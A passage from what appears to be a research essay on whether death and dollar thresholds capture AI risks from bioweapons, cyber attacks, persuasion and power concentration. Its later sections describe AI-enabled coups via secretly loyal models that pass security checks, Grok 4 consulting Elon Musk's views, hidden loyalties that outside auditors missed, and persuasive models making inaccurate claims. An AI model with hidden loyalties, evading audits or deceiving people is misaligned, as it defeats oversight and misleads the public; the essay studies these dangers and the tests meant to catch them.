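These answers fit poorly with the earlier survey, whose experts said that a model as good as o3 would raise the risk to 1.5%. Parry and colleagues questioned their forecasters after o3 passed that test, and the median was still 0.3%. The two panels were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that people who forecast the risk if AI gains an ability may not give the same forecast once AI has it. Individual forecasters also disagreed widely, with the middle half of the first answers running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

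### Counting deaths that nobody has seen

No one has yet deliberately caused an epidemic that killed on this scale. Sceptics can therefore object that biology fits a casualty threshold because of hypothetical attacks, and that most real ones would not have reached even the lowest cutoff.

Much of the uncertainty is about how many people would try to start an epidemic, which Righetti found especially hard to estimate. Public reports of incidents involving one toxin suggest about 0.3 a year in the United States, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend such an attack. His death toll figures come from natural pandemics, and a deliberate one might be milder if attackers chose the virus that was easiest to make. The specialists he surveyed thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the natural record implies.

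Deaths from an epidemic are hard to predict, even though they are easy to count afterward. The reviewers' ranges widen at each step of the model, spanning about a factor of ten for the number of people who could make a virus, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

OpenAI says in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it is not acceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological attack happens before deciding on safeguards. Cirillo and Taleb argue for precaution more broadly, noting that the Dutch build their dykes for the highest seas, not average ones.

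If the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic is 0.15%, the chance of seeing none in 50 years is 93%. At Righetti's higher figure of about 1%, it is still 59%. Half a century without an attack would therefore do little to show which figure was right, and the first clear evidence might be an attack that kills millions of people.

This is a good reason to act before an attack, but it doesn't tell us how much to spend. Anyone can make a danger look important by attaching a tiny probability to a huge enough toll. A huge toll is more credible for biology than for most dangers, because natural pandemics have killed millions of people. Estimates of how likely someone is to cause a pandemic deliberately, and of how much AI would help, are still conjecture.

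Righetti favours targeted safeguards and would weigh tens of thousands of expected deaths a year against other public health priorities, including natural pandemics. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought such safeguards could remove most of the added risk. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if companies also prevented users from tricking models into helping and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

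## Why do cyber attacks reach dollar cutoffs first, and at what height do they stop?

Cyber attacks can cost billions of dollars without injuring anyone, mainly because so many organisations depend on the same software. An attacker who finds a flaw in it can strike thousands or millions of users at once. The American Academy of Actuaries gives the example of WannaCry in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*. WannaCry was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. In 2017 it exploited a weakness in Microsoft Windows, encrypted files and demanded payment to unlock them.

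A second worm, NotPetya, struck a few weeks later and reached at least 65 countries. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) traces both attacks to tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked that April.

### How the losses add up

Most of the cost of a cyber attack usually arises while the computers are down. In August 2025 an attack forced the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover to stop production, which disrupted more than 5,000 UK organisations, including suppliers and dealers. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates cyber incidents, estimated the cost at £1.9 billion, including interrupted business, emergency response, rebuilding IT systems and supply chain losses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*.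 BusinessCloud reports that lost manufacturing output made up most of the total.

These losses grow with each day of delay. A five-week shutdown at a factory that makes $20 million worth of cars a day costs $700 million in output, even if the attacker never reaches the machines on the assembly line.

Ransoms are small by comparison. CSIS's *Who Pays?* lists payments of $4.4 million by Colonial Pipeline, $15 million by the casino operator Caesars and $19 million by a law firm. It would take more than 50 payments of $19 million to reach $1 billion.

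The damage is also limited because it depends on how long the disruption lasts. Once engineers have restored the systems from backups and repaired the flaw, losses slow down, and a factory may later make up some of its missed production. Disconnecting an infected computer is also much easier than isolating everyone who might have a virus. WannaCry stopped spreading after seven hours because its code contained an accidental "kill switch".

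### Five large events

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) collects published estimates of the largest cyber losses since 1998. The table includes several of these, along with an alternative estimate for WannaCry from Halstead and Righetti and the Cyber Monitoring Centre's figure for Jaguar Land Rover. The dollar conversion of the Jaguar Land Rover figure comes from TechRadar's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack could be the costliest in UK history*. The last column compares each loss with $200 billion, the lowest reading of OpenAI's "hundreds of billions".

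| Event | Estimated loss | Who made the estimate | Share of $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | The White House | 5% |
| WannaCry, 2017 | $4 billion | Cyence, a cyber analytics firm | 2% |
| WannaCry, 2017 (alternative) | About $1 billion | Halstead and Righetti | 0.5% |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $1.35–1.6 billion | UnitedHealth, its parent company | 0.7–0.8% |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion ($2.6 billion) | Cyber Monitoring Centre | 1.3% |
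| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 (not an attack) | $1.7 billion | Johansmeyer, relying on Cyence | 0.9% |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 (alternative) | $5.4 billion | Parametrix, a cyber analytics firm | 2.7% |

Every event reaches roughly $1 billion in losses, and none comes near $200 billion. The CrowdStrike outage is a useful comparison because it was an accident. The security company sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. The loss was about as large as those from some of the attacks, which suggests that the cost depends more on many computers failing at once than on an attacker's intentions.

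Some of the figures are weak. The figure for Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, is an April 2024 forecast of the attack's cost to UnitedHealth that year, so it leaves out losses to hospitals and doctors. For NotPetya, RAND researchers gave a range of $3 billion to $57 billion, and Johansmeyer discards both ends as outliers. But even $57 billion is less than a third of the $200 billion cutoff. The uncertainty matters more at the $1 billion cutoff, which WannaCry clearly passes on Cyence's estimate but may not on Halstead and Righetti's.

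### The record since 1998

Johansmeyer counts 24 "cyber catastrophes" between 1998 and 2024, defined as events that affected many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Sorting his estimates by size shows how much the count depends on the cutoff.

| Cutoff (2025 dollars) | Events in 1998–2008 | Events in 2009–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 16 | 6 |
| $10 billion | 9 | 1 |
| $50 billion | 2 | 0 |
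| $100 billion | 0 | 0 |
| $200 billion | 0 | 0 |

There have been six billion-dollar events since 2009, or about one every three years. One was the CrowdStrike outage, and Johansmeyer puts two others at exactly $1 billion, so they would not pass a cutoff of "more than" $1 billion.

All 24 events together cost about $356 billion, so a single attack would have to do more than half that much damage to reach $200 billion. By comparison, natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024 alone.

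The older figures are especially doubtful. Johansmeyer's two largest losses, $73 billion for the SoBig worm of 2003 and $72.8 billion for MyDoom in 2004, both depend on Mi2g, a firm that published no method and that other specialists accused of spreading fear. Many of his other sources are popular lists of the worst computer viruses, which tend to repeat one another. Halstead and Righetti describe WannaCry and NotPetya as plausibly the most damaging cyber attacks ever. If they are right, the estimates for SoBig and MyDoom are too high, no attack has caused losses much above $10 billion, and OpenAI's cutoff is about 20 times the largest loss on record.

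Johansmeyer's count also leaves out attacks on a single company, such as the breach of the credit agency Equifax, which cost $1.4 billion according to his article for The Loop, *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover might be excluded for the same reason. A law like SB 53 does not require many victims, so the rate of billion-dollar attacks relevant to it is probably somewhat higher than the rate in his count.

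About 82% of the losses in Johansmeyer's record come from 1998 to 2004. He thinks cyber catastrophes have become rarer and milder partly because defences have matured, and he sees little sign that future ones will be devastating. That is a reasonable reading of the past, but nearly all of the record predates AI that could do much to help an attacker.

### What would it take to reach hundreds of billions?

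Only hypothetical attacks have passed the higher cutoff. A 2015 study commissioned by Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, estimated that an attack blacking out the northeastern United States would cost from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. A second study, in 2023, estimated that a broad attack on the world's financial system would cost $3.5 trillion over five years. Johansmeyer finds predictions like these hard to believe because they extrapolate so far from so little data.

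GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (2026) estimates that to cause $100 billion of damage, an attacker would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyber attack on a power grid has caused. The report finds no single technical obstacle that AI could remove to make this easy. The attacker would need many different skills and would have to coordinate attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets.

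Worms might get closer to $200 billion with less effort. NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, and WannaCry had a kill switch. Halstead and Righetti estimate that with modest changes to the code, worst-case versions of either could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. That is half of $200 billion, but the estimate is too rough to rule out a loss twice as large.

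How much a dollar threshold favors cyber therefore depends on the height of the cutoff. Past attacks are enough to qualify cyber at $1 billion, but at $200 billion it qualifies only if people accept a scenario with no precedent, much as they must for a deliberate pandemic. For biology, natural epidemics at least show that losses on that scale are possible.

OpenAI tracks cyber anyway, because its framework requires a plausible path to severe harm but not a past example. At its "High" threshold, the fear is that AI will greatly increase the number of ordinary attacks. At "Critical", a single attacker might cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. Damage from ordinary attacks can reach hundreds of billions of dollars only if many attacks are counted together, which OpenAI's definition allows and California's does not.

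GovAI suggests a cutoff between the two. It argues that $10 billion may be a more useful trigger for safeguards against grid attacks, because attacks of that size look much easier to carry out than larger ones. An AI model that let unskilled people cause $100 billion of damage to the grid would probably pose even more serious dangers elsewhere, so its developer would already have other reasons to act.

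### What the estimates contain

Cyber losses are easier to state in dollars than deaths are, but honest estimates of the same attack can differ severalfold because they include different losses.

Insured losses, the part that insurers pay, are comparatively well documented, and analysts use them to check estimates of total losses. Johansmeyer preferred Cyence's figure for CrowdStrike largely because Parametrix's higher estimate did not fit what the insurance industry expected to pay. For MOVEit, a 2023 attack through file-transfer software, he chose $1 billion over a published figure of $15.8 billion after consulting an insurance expert.

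This check works only if the analyst knows what share of the loss insurance covers. Suppose insurers pay out $1 billion after an attack. The total loss is $1.25 billion if their policies covered 80% of it, and $5 billion if they covered 20%. The first total is just above California's $1 billion cutoff, while the second is five times the cutoff.

SB 53 also counts only damage to property or loss of it, which excludes business interruption. Lost output accounts for more than half of the $2.6 billion cost of the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, the costliest cyber attack in British history. Less than $1.3 billion remains, and much of that may not be property damage either. The attack might therefore fall short of California's monetary threshold even if an AI model had carried it out without human oversight, as the law also requires. Damage from a worm that wipes data is more likely to count, since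 data can be intangible property, but lost files are harder to price than cars that a factory never built.

Some estimates also leave out costs that readers would expect them to include. ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack* reports that the Cyber Monitoring Centre's cost estimate excludes any ransom. The estimated range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion is narrow for this field.

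Yearly totals are far less certain. Published estimates of the global cost of cybercrime range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars (GovAI, *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*). This makes it hard to say how much AI would have to help criminals before a developer should act. If the true total is $50 billion, AI would have to raise cybercrime by 2% to add $1 billion, and make it five times as large to add $200 billion. If the total is $20 trillion, a 1% increase would add $200 billion. For this reason, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) set out to establish a better baseline in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, and later added calculations of the AI uplift needed to cause an extra $1 billion or $10 billion of damage.

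### Why deaths are few and hard to count

A cyber attack usually kills only by disrupting something else, such as a hospital or a power supply. WannaCry caused hospitals to cancel or postpone operations and admissions, according to Security Boulevard's *London Calling* (2024). A patient whose heart operation is postponed by three weeks may die in the meantime, but the death certificate will list heart disease, and nobody can be sure that he would have survived the operation.

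Researchers can instead compare death rates during an attack with the rates they would otherwise expect, but the effect at any one hospital may be too small to detect. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 inpatients during an attack and 3% of them would normally die. If the attack raises the rate to 3.3%, it kills three people. But chance alone would often move the total by five or more in either direction, so those three deaths would not stand out. Pooling data from many attacks makes an effect easier to detect.

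The comparison can also mislead because a hospital without working computers may send its less urgent cases elsewhere, leaving sicker patients who were more likely to die even without the outage. Ambulances may take other patients to a neighbouring hospital, whose own patients then wait longer. Any deaths there would not appear in the attacked hospital's figures.

Even if pooled data gave a reliable estimate of deaths from cyber attacks, those deaths might not count toward a casualty threshold. If ransomware gangs attacked 100 hospitals separately over several years and caused three deaths at each, the 300 deaths would come from 100 incidents, none of them close to California's cutoff of more than 50 casualties. A single attack on a shared supplier that disabled 17 such hospitals would kill 51 people, which would exceed the cutoff. Cyber attacks could therefore pass a low casualty threshold,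 but reaching the thousands in OpenAI's definition would probably require something much larger, such as a long blackout.

### Putting a price on AI's help

Most attempts to model AI-assisted cyber attacks leave out deaths. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI and elsewhere, acknowledges that attacks on critical infrastructure may kill people. But for simplicity it measures all harm in US dollars, even in its two scenarios about sabotaging infrastructure.

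The model has six steps:

1. The researchers choose nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
2. They break each attack into stages, using a public catalogue of hackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK. The attack fails if any required stage fails.
3. They estimate the yearly damage with little or no help from AI.
4. They choose tests of AI ability that might indicate how much a model would help. They use Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-contest puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities.
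5. Experts estimate how the number of attackers, their attempts per year, their chance of success and the damage from each success would change if a model could solve a given task.
6. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them, which gives a spread of possible losses per year.

Because the four factors multiply, moderate changes can have a large combined effect. If 100 gangs each made 20 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $500,000 of damage per success, the expected loss would be $50 million a year. If AI raised each factor by half, the loss would be about $253 million, roughly five times as much. Murray and colleagues found that no single factor explained the increase across their scenarios.

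The best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The rise was largest for phishing, but neither test measures the ability to trick people, so the link between the test scores and that result is particularly weak. The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, which the researchers attribute partly to a belief that AI tools would slow skilled attackers and partly to estimate ranges that were too narrow.

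Those estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that the researchers asked to play five imaginary specialists. Nine human experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Where the researchers could compare the two groups, the humans expected much larger increases in total loss, sometimes more than ten times as large, so the model's results for the other eight scenarios may be too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and present the work mainly as a way to show experts where they disagree.

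Halstead and Righetti modelled the narrower danger of worms that destroy or encrypt data. They identified the main obstacle for attackers as developing an "elite exploit", a way to take over widely used software without the victim clicking on anything. They assumed that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop one within three months, and that developers release AI models with this capability openly and without safeguards.

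The model implies that this would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm attack. Cybersecurity experts and superforecasters also gave direct estimates. Their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their estimate of expected damage from all such attacks rose to tens of billions of dollars. That is far above California's $1 billion cutoff but below OpenAI's, though it is an expected yearly loss rather than the loss from one attack.

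Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, and Halstead and Righetti treat the results as rough orders of magnitude. They finished collecting answers in January 2026, before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model far better at writing exploits than its predecessors. The median expert had expected AI to give hackers this much help in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

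## Why do persuasion and power concentration fit neither unit?

People can estimate the dollar cost of a cyber attack from the damaged systems and lost output. Successful persuasion changes what people believe or do, and several more steps must follow before that change leads to a death or a financial loss. Power concentration can be complete before anyone is hurt or loses money.

### Small effects on many people

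Suppose one candidate is going to win an election by 50,000 votes out of 10 million. A covert campaign sends AI-written messages to 3 million of the voters and persuades 1% of them, or 30,000 people, to switch from that candidate to the other. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin moves by 60,000 and the other candidate wins. None of the 30,000 has been injured or lost property, and most will never know that the campaign influenced them.

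Deaths and dollars can be added up because the thousandth death counts as much as the first. The harm from switching votes depends on how close the election is. A campaign that switches 30,000 votes can change who takes office in a close race, but not in one where the leading candidate is 100,000 votes ahead. Even a perfect count of switched votes would therefore be a poor measure of the harm.

### Other people's choices

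Suppose someone uses a model to run a campaign spreading a false story that the measles vaccine causes infertility. A mother reads it in March and cancels her son's vaccination appointment in June, and he dies of measles the following January. To attribute his death to the campaign, an investigator would need to know that she would otherwise have kept the appointment. But she may have distrusted her doctor for years, or heard the same story from her sister.

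Phishing also works by deception, but the victim loses the money as soon as they make the mistake, and the bank has a record of it. In the vaccine case, a person made a decision between the campaign and the death, and many people would hold her at least partly responsible. That may be a reason to blame the campaign less, but a risk estimate should still count the death, since its purpose is only to measure how many more children die because of the campaign.

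### Influence with no starting date

Unlike a covert campaign, some influence has no organiser or beginning. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested 24 language models on requests for help gaining power or reducing someone else's. They varied the nationalities of the user and of the person or group who would be affected. In requests that set the American side against the Chinese side, swapping the two changed the refusal rate by at most 1.7 percentage points.

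A gap of 1.7 percentage points is tiny in any one conversation, but over 10 million such requests it would mean 170,000 people getting a different answer. Martorell and colleagues warn that such biases could shift the distribution of power even if nobody intends it. There would be no incident to investigate. Comparison with normal years, which can reveal an epidemic's toll, would not help much either, because the influence would build up gradually and reach nearly everyone.

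### Persuasion and manipulation

In the Google DeepMind post *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) contrasts a model that gives someone facts to help them make a sound healthcare decision with one that frightens them into a decision that damages their health. King calls the first "beneficial (rational) persuasion", which uses evidence to help people choose in their own interest. The second is "harmful manipulation", which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick people into harmful choices.

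The same persuasive ability can be used for good or harm. The Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) mentions research at Cornell and MIT in which chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. A test that only counted changed minds could give those chatbots the same score as one used for propaganda.

Somebody therefore has to judge the means, the result or both, and either can be bad without the other. A campaign might use an invented statistic to frighten a smoker into quitting. An adviser might fairly explain a risky investment to a client who then loses his savings. King's definition of harmful manipulation requires both bad means and a harmful choice, so it appears to exclude both cases.

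Judging the result is especially awkward in politics, because a company that calls a vote for a particular party harmful has taken sides. It can still judge the means, since a message that gives the wrong polling date is deceptive whoever benefits. But politicians routinely use fear and selective facts, and people don't agree on when this becomes manipulation. Google DeepMind's researchers measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether it changed minds, but neither figure measures the amount of harm. King also reports that success on one subject did not predict success on another, so a developer would learn little from a single test of "persuasiveness".

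The danger of persuasion also depends on the audience, so one message might need several scores. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to children or to people in authoritarian states.

An AI safety researcher, speaking anonymously, called this category more amorphous and ambivalent than biological or cyber risks. Biology is also ambivalent in one sense, because the laboratory skills that help someone make a virus also help make vaccines. But evaluators agree that a death from a released virus is a harm.

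### Things without a price

Suppose forged recordings of a candidate mislead voters in a regional election, and a court orders a new vote at a cost of $40 million. That sum pays for ballots and staff and doesn't measure the harm of the deception. If the court let the result stand instead, the cost would be zero, but voters would be worse off because they would be stuck with a government that won by fraud.

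Governments can put a price on a small risk of death partly because people accept such risks for money, for example by taking a dangerous job for higher pay. No comparable market exists for a fair election. Selling a vote is illegal, and the typical bribe would be a poor measure of what an honest count is worth to everyone else. Trust is just as hard to price, because after enough forgeries people may stop believing genuine recordings too, which harms honest speakers.

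An analyst can still count later consequences, such as a riot or slower economic growth, but a country could lose its fair elections without either.

### Losing control of the people in charge

Power concentration raises some of the same problems, but its central harm is different. It would leave most people with no meaningful say in decisions that shape their lives, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, a group that recommends careers working on global problems. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions for the extreme case: AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order must become one that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

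None of those conditions mentions deaths or money. Suppose a president cancels an election and AI systems that answer only to her take over the army's communications. The generals see that resistance is hopeless and nobody fires a shot, so on that day the coup measures zero in both deaths and dollars.

If her government kills 500 opponents a year for the next 40 years, 20,000 people will die, but the total won't reach 2,000, the lowest reading of OpenAI's "thousands", until the end of the fourth year. By then nobody can remove her. California's single-incident rule might never add the deaths together. Even if she rules mildly and kills no one, her citizens have lost their protection in case she or a successor becomes brutal.

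This differs from ordinary misrule in being permanent, and Stead and Hobbs describe several ways AI could make it so. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of workers and soldiers, and of officers and officials who could turn against them. If AI systems do those jobs, people lose that leverage. A dictator's death might also change less than it used to if AI systems kept enforcing his values. Stead and Hobbs also count control over what people know and believe as a form of disempowerment, so persuasion can be a route to power.

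### How AI could make a coup easier

The best-known account is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought. A coup normally needs many supporters, any of whom might refuse to take part or warn someone. According to the report, advanced AI could remove that need in three ways.

The most direct way to concentrate power is for a head of state or military commander to replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him alone. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, but a robot army trained to obey him might not.

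An AI system's loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI project might build systems that pass every security check, work normally for the army or government that buys them, and later help him seize power.

Finally, a few people inside a company or government might have exclusive access to abilities that no one else can match, in fields such as weapons design, strategy, hacking and persuasion. A mild version of this has already happened. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model through a programme called Glasswing, which let chosen partners strengthen their defences first. *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Anthropic has by all accounts behaved responsibly, but warns that one private company now decides which infrastructure deserves protection and whom to trust with dangerous capabilities.

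In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a slower path to concentrated power than a coup. In this scenario, America still holds elections and the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins, but a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. The public goes along because it is getting rich. Unlike a coup, this path has no dated incident to count, and a purely economic measure might even show an improvement.

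### Tests for power grabs and hidden loyalty

Researchers have nevertheless begun to test for these dangers, mainly by asking models to help bring them about. In March 2026, Hall tested five frontier models in *The Dictatorship Eval*, using 138 scenarios based on methods that authoritarian governments have used. The models differed enormously in how often they refused overt requests, and they generally resisted less when the purpose was less explicit.

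*PowerBench* separates gaining power from taking it. Models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user would gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of those in which someone else would lose power without the user gaining any, and 23.6% of those in which the user would take power from someone else. For requests to take power, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society. The models therefore already respond to the scale of a power grab, even though nobody has converted that scale into deaths or dollars.

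The models respond much less to who is asking. Martorell and colleagues described some users as newcomers and others as already dominant, and found no detectable effect on refusals within any single type of request and a modest effect when they pooled the types. This gap is significant because a newcomer who takes power from a dominant rival may spread it more widely, while a dominant actor who takes more is concentrating it. High refusal rates are not always good either, since many attempts to gain power are ordinary, such as seeking a promotion.

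Tests like these also examine only the versions of a model that outsiders can use. Hall points out that they would reveal nothing about a company leader who can change the model at will. A similar gap may exist for government customers. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" that tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that the document doesn't govern the models Anthropic supplies to the Department of Defense.

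Secret loyalty needs a different kind of test, because a model could refuse every stranger who asks for help seizing power and still help the person it serves. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. In July 2025, users of xAI's Grok 4 saw it look up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended, but it shows what favouring one person could look like in a commercial product.

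The same researchers propose "principal-specific evaluations" in a summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*. Testers would list the people and organisations most likely to corrupt a model, put the model in situations where their interests are at stake, and compare its behaviour with how it behaves in closely matched cases. For example, they might ask it to assess two bids for a contract that differ only in the bidder's name. Passing these tests would be weak reassurance, because researchers have already trained models with narrow secret loyalties that auditors missed when they could only question the models from outside. The agenda therefore also recommends that developers restrict access to the training process, even for their own executives.

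It is unclear who should run such tests on AI that governments use. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret loyalties in government AI* notes that the only American agencies in a position to run them belong to the executive branch, which has great leverage over AI companies and could itself benefit from a hidden loyalty.

### Is an uncounted harm a smaller one?

A sceptic might accept all these obstacles and still conclude that the units work properly. Deaths are irreversible, whereas people can correct false beliefs and voters can remove a bad government at the next election. If an influence operation did grave damage, that damage should eventually show up as violence or poverty. And without a unit, anybody can call an opponent's propaganda catastrophic.

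There is also a case for leaving these risks to other institutions. Goldman and Kahn report that in 2025 OpenAI stopped testing for persuasion before release and said it would rely on its terms of service, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and monitoring for violations. The anonymous researcher thought this reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. Countries already have electoral law and media policy, made by people voters can remove. Hall describes a related objection to having models refuse political requests. A request to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" might come from an ordinary civil servant or from a government building a system of repression, and a model often can't distinguish the two. Many people would not want a private company to decide what an elected government may ask for. Hall thinks this objection and the worry behind the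 tests are both partly right.

The sceptic mistakes harms that are hard to count for small ones. The Rajneeshees poisoned salad bars in Oregon as part of a plan to keep voters at home during a county election. If they had kept voters at home with a convincing lie about the polling date instead, the threat to the county's government would have been just as serious, but there would have been no casualties.

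Electoral law doesn't replace testing, just as laws against murder don't make biological evaluations unnecessary. An election regulator can punish a campaign it discovers, but it usually can't examine a model before release, as the developer can. European regulators seem to have accepted part of this argument. According to Goldman and Kahn, members of the European Parliament complained in April 2025 that a draft of the EU's Code of Practice had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final Code made manipulation one of its four mandatory risks.

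The sceptic's argument that mistakes can be corrected is reasonable for most persuasion, but it fails for extreme power concentration. It relies on the next election, and people who have seized power may not hold one or may not let the result matter. For persuasion, a missing estimate doesn't show whether the harm is small or large, so anyone who thinks AI persuasion could be catastrophic still has to show how many minds it can change and what those people then do.

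## How strongly can AI change minds, and how is that measured?

Researchers usually measure an AI model's persuasiveness with a randomised experiment. They ask people how much they agree with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to talk with a model that argues for the statement or to be in a control group. Afterward, they ask everyone the same question again.

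Suppose both groups start with an average score of 45. Afterward, the AI group averages 57 and the control group 47. The effect of the conversation is the difference between these final averages, 10 percentage points. The control group's 2-point rise shows how much answers change without persuasion, perhaps because people think harder about a question the second time.

An effect of 10 points is an average, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. Every participant might have moved from 70 to 80, in which case nobody changed sides, or one in ten might have moved by 100 points and the rest not at all.

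The result also depends on what the control group did. If its members chatted about something neutral, the study measures the full effect of the persuasive conversation. If they read a one-sided leaflet, the study measures only the model's advantage over the leaflet, so the same model will look weaker. Researchers have used both kinds of control, so it is risky to compare effects from different studies.

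A score on a scale records an *attitude*. An *intention* is what someone says they will do, and *behaviour* is what they do. A woman's support for a plan to ban petrol cars might rise from 40 to 60, and she might promise to sign a petition but never sign it. Her new attitude may also fade, so researchers sometimes ask again weeks or months later to measure *persistence*. Lasting changes in behaviour matter most for harm, but most of the evidence concerns attitudes, which are much easier to measure.

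### What makes a model persuasive?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. The models argued for 707 political positions in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average.

A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted attitudes by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for an August 2024 version. The two were probably about the same size, so the difference seems to come from post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. By comparison, the researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power in the initial training would add 1.6 points.

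Conversation was more persuasive than a written message. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 shifted attitudes by about 6.9 points, while talking to the same model shifted them by 10.5. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many commentators have feared, added less than half a point on average.

Facts helped much more. Models told to focus on facts and evidence had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

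However, the claims became less accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift attitudes by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims made with this combination were inaccurate, about twice the usual share.

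The falsehoods themselves don't seem to be what persuades people, even though there appears to be a trade-off between persuasion and truth. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce as many facts as possible may run out of true ones. If so, a developer could make its model more honest without making it much less persuasive.

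The researchers also found an inexpensive way to make a weak model more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict which replies would change someone's mind, and used it to choose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, which at least matched the August 2024 GPT-4o. A developer that tests only the unmodified version of an open model could therefore underestimate how persuasive other people can make it.

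### Voters in real elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues used similar experiments to study real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Brief chats moved potential voters in all three countries toward the candidate they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In the United States, potential voters shifted by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale after about six minutes, according to Petrova's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (2025).

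That is smaller than the typical effect on policy questions, possibly because voters had already heard a lot about the candidates. A 4-point shift also may not change a vote, since someone whose support for a candidate rises from 10 to 14 will almost certainly still vote for somebody else.

As in the British experiments, facts were persuasive. Nature Asia (2025) reports that evidence about policy persuaded people more than arguments about personality, and that models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect might differ in a real campaign, where voters could be more trusting or ignore the message.

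### AI against expert human persuaders

An effect of 10 points is hard to interpret without knowing what a skilled person could achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared six AI models with several groups of human persuaders. The study included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

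To encourage the elite debaters to perform well, the researchers let them choose the policy positions that everyone would argue for, paid them for about eight hours of research, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral subject.

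| Persuader | Average shift in attitude (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 to 14 |

During the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They did slightly better afterward, though the improvement could be due to chance. No individual debater came close to the AI average.

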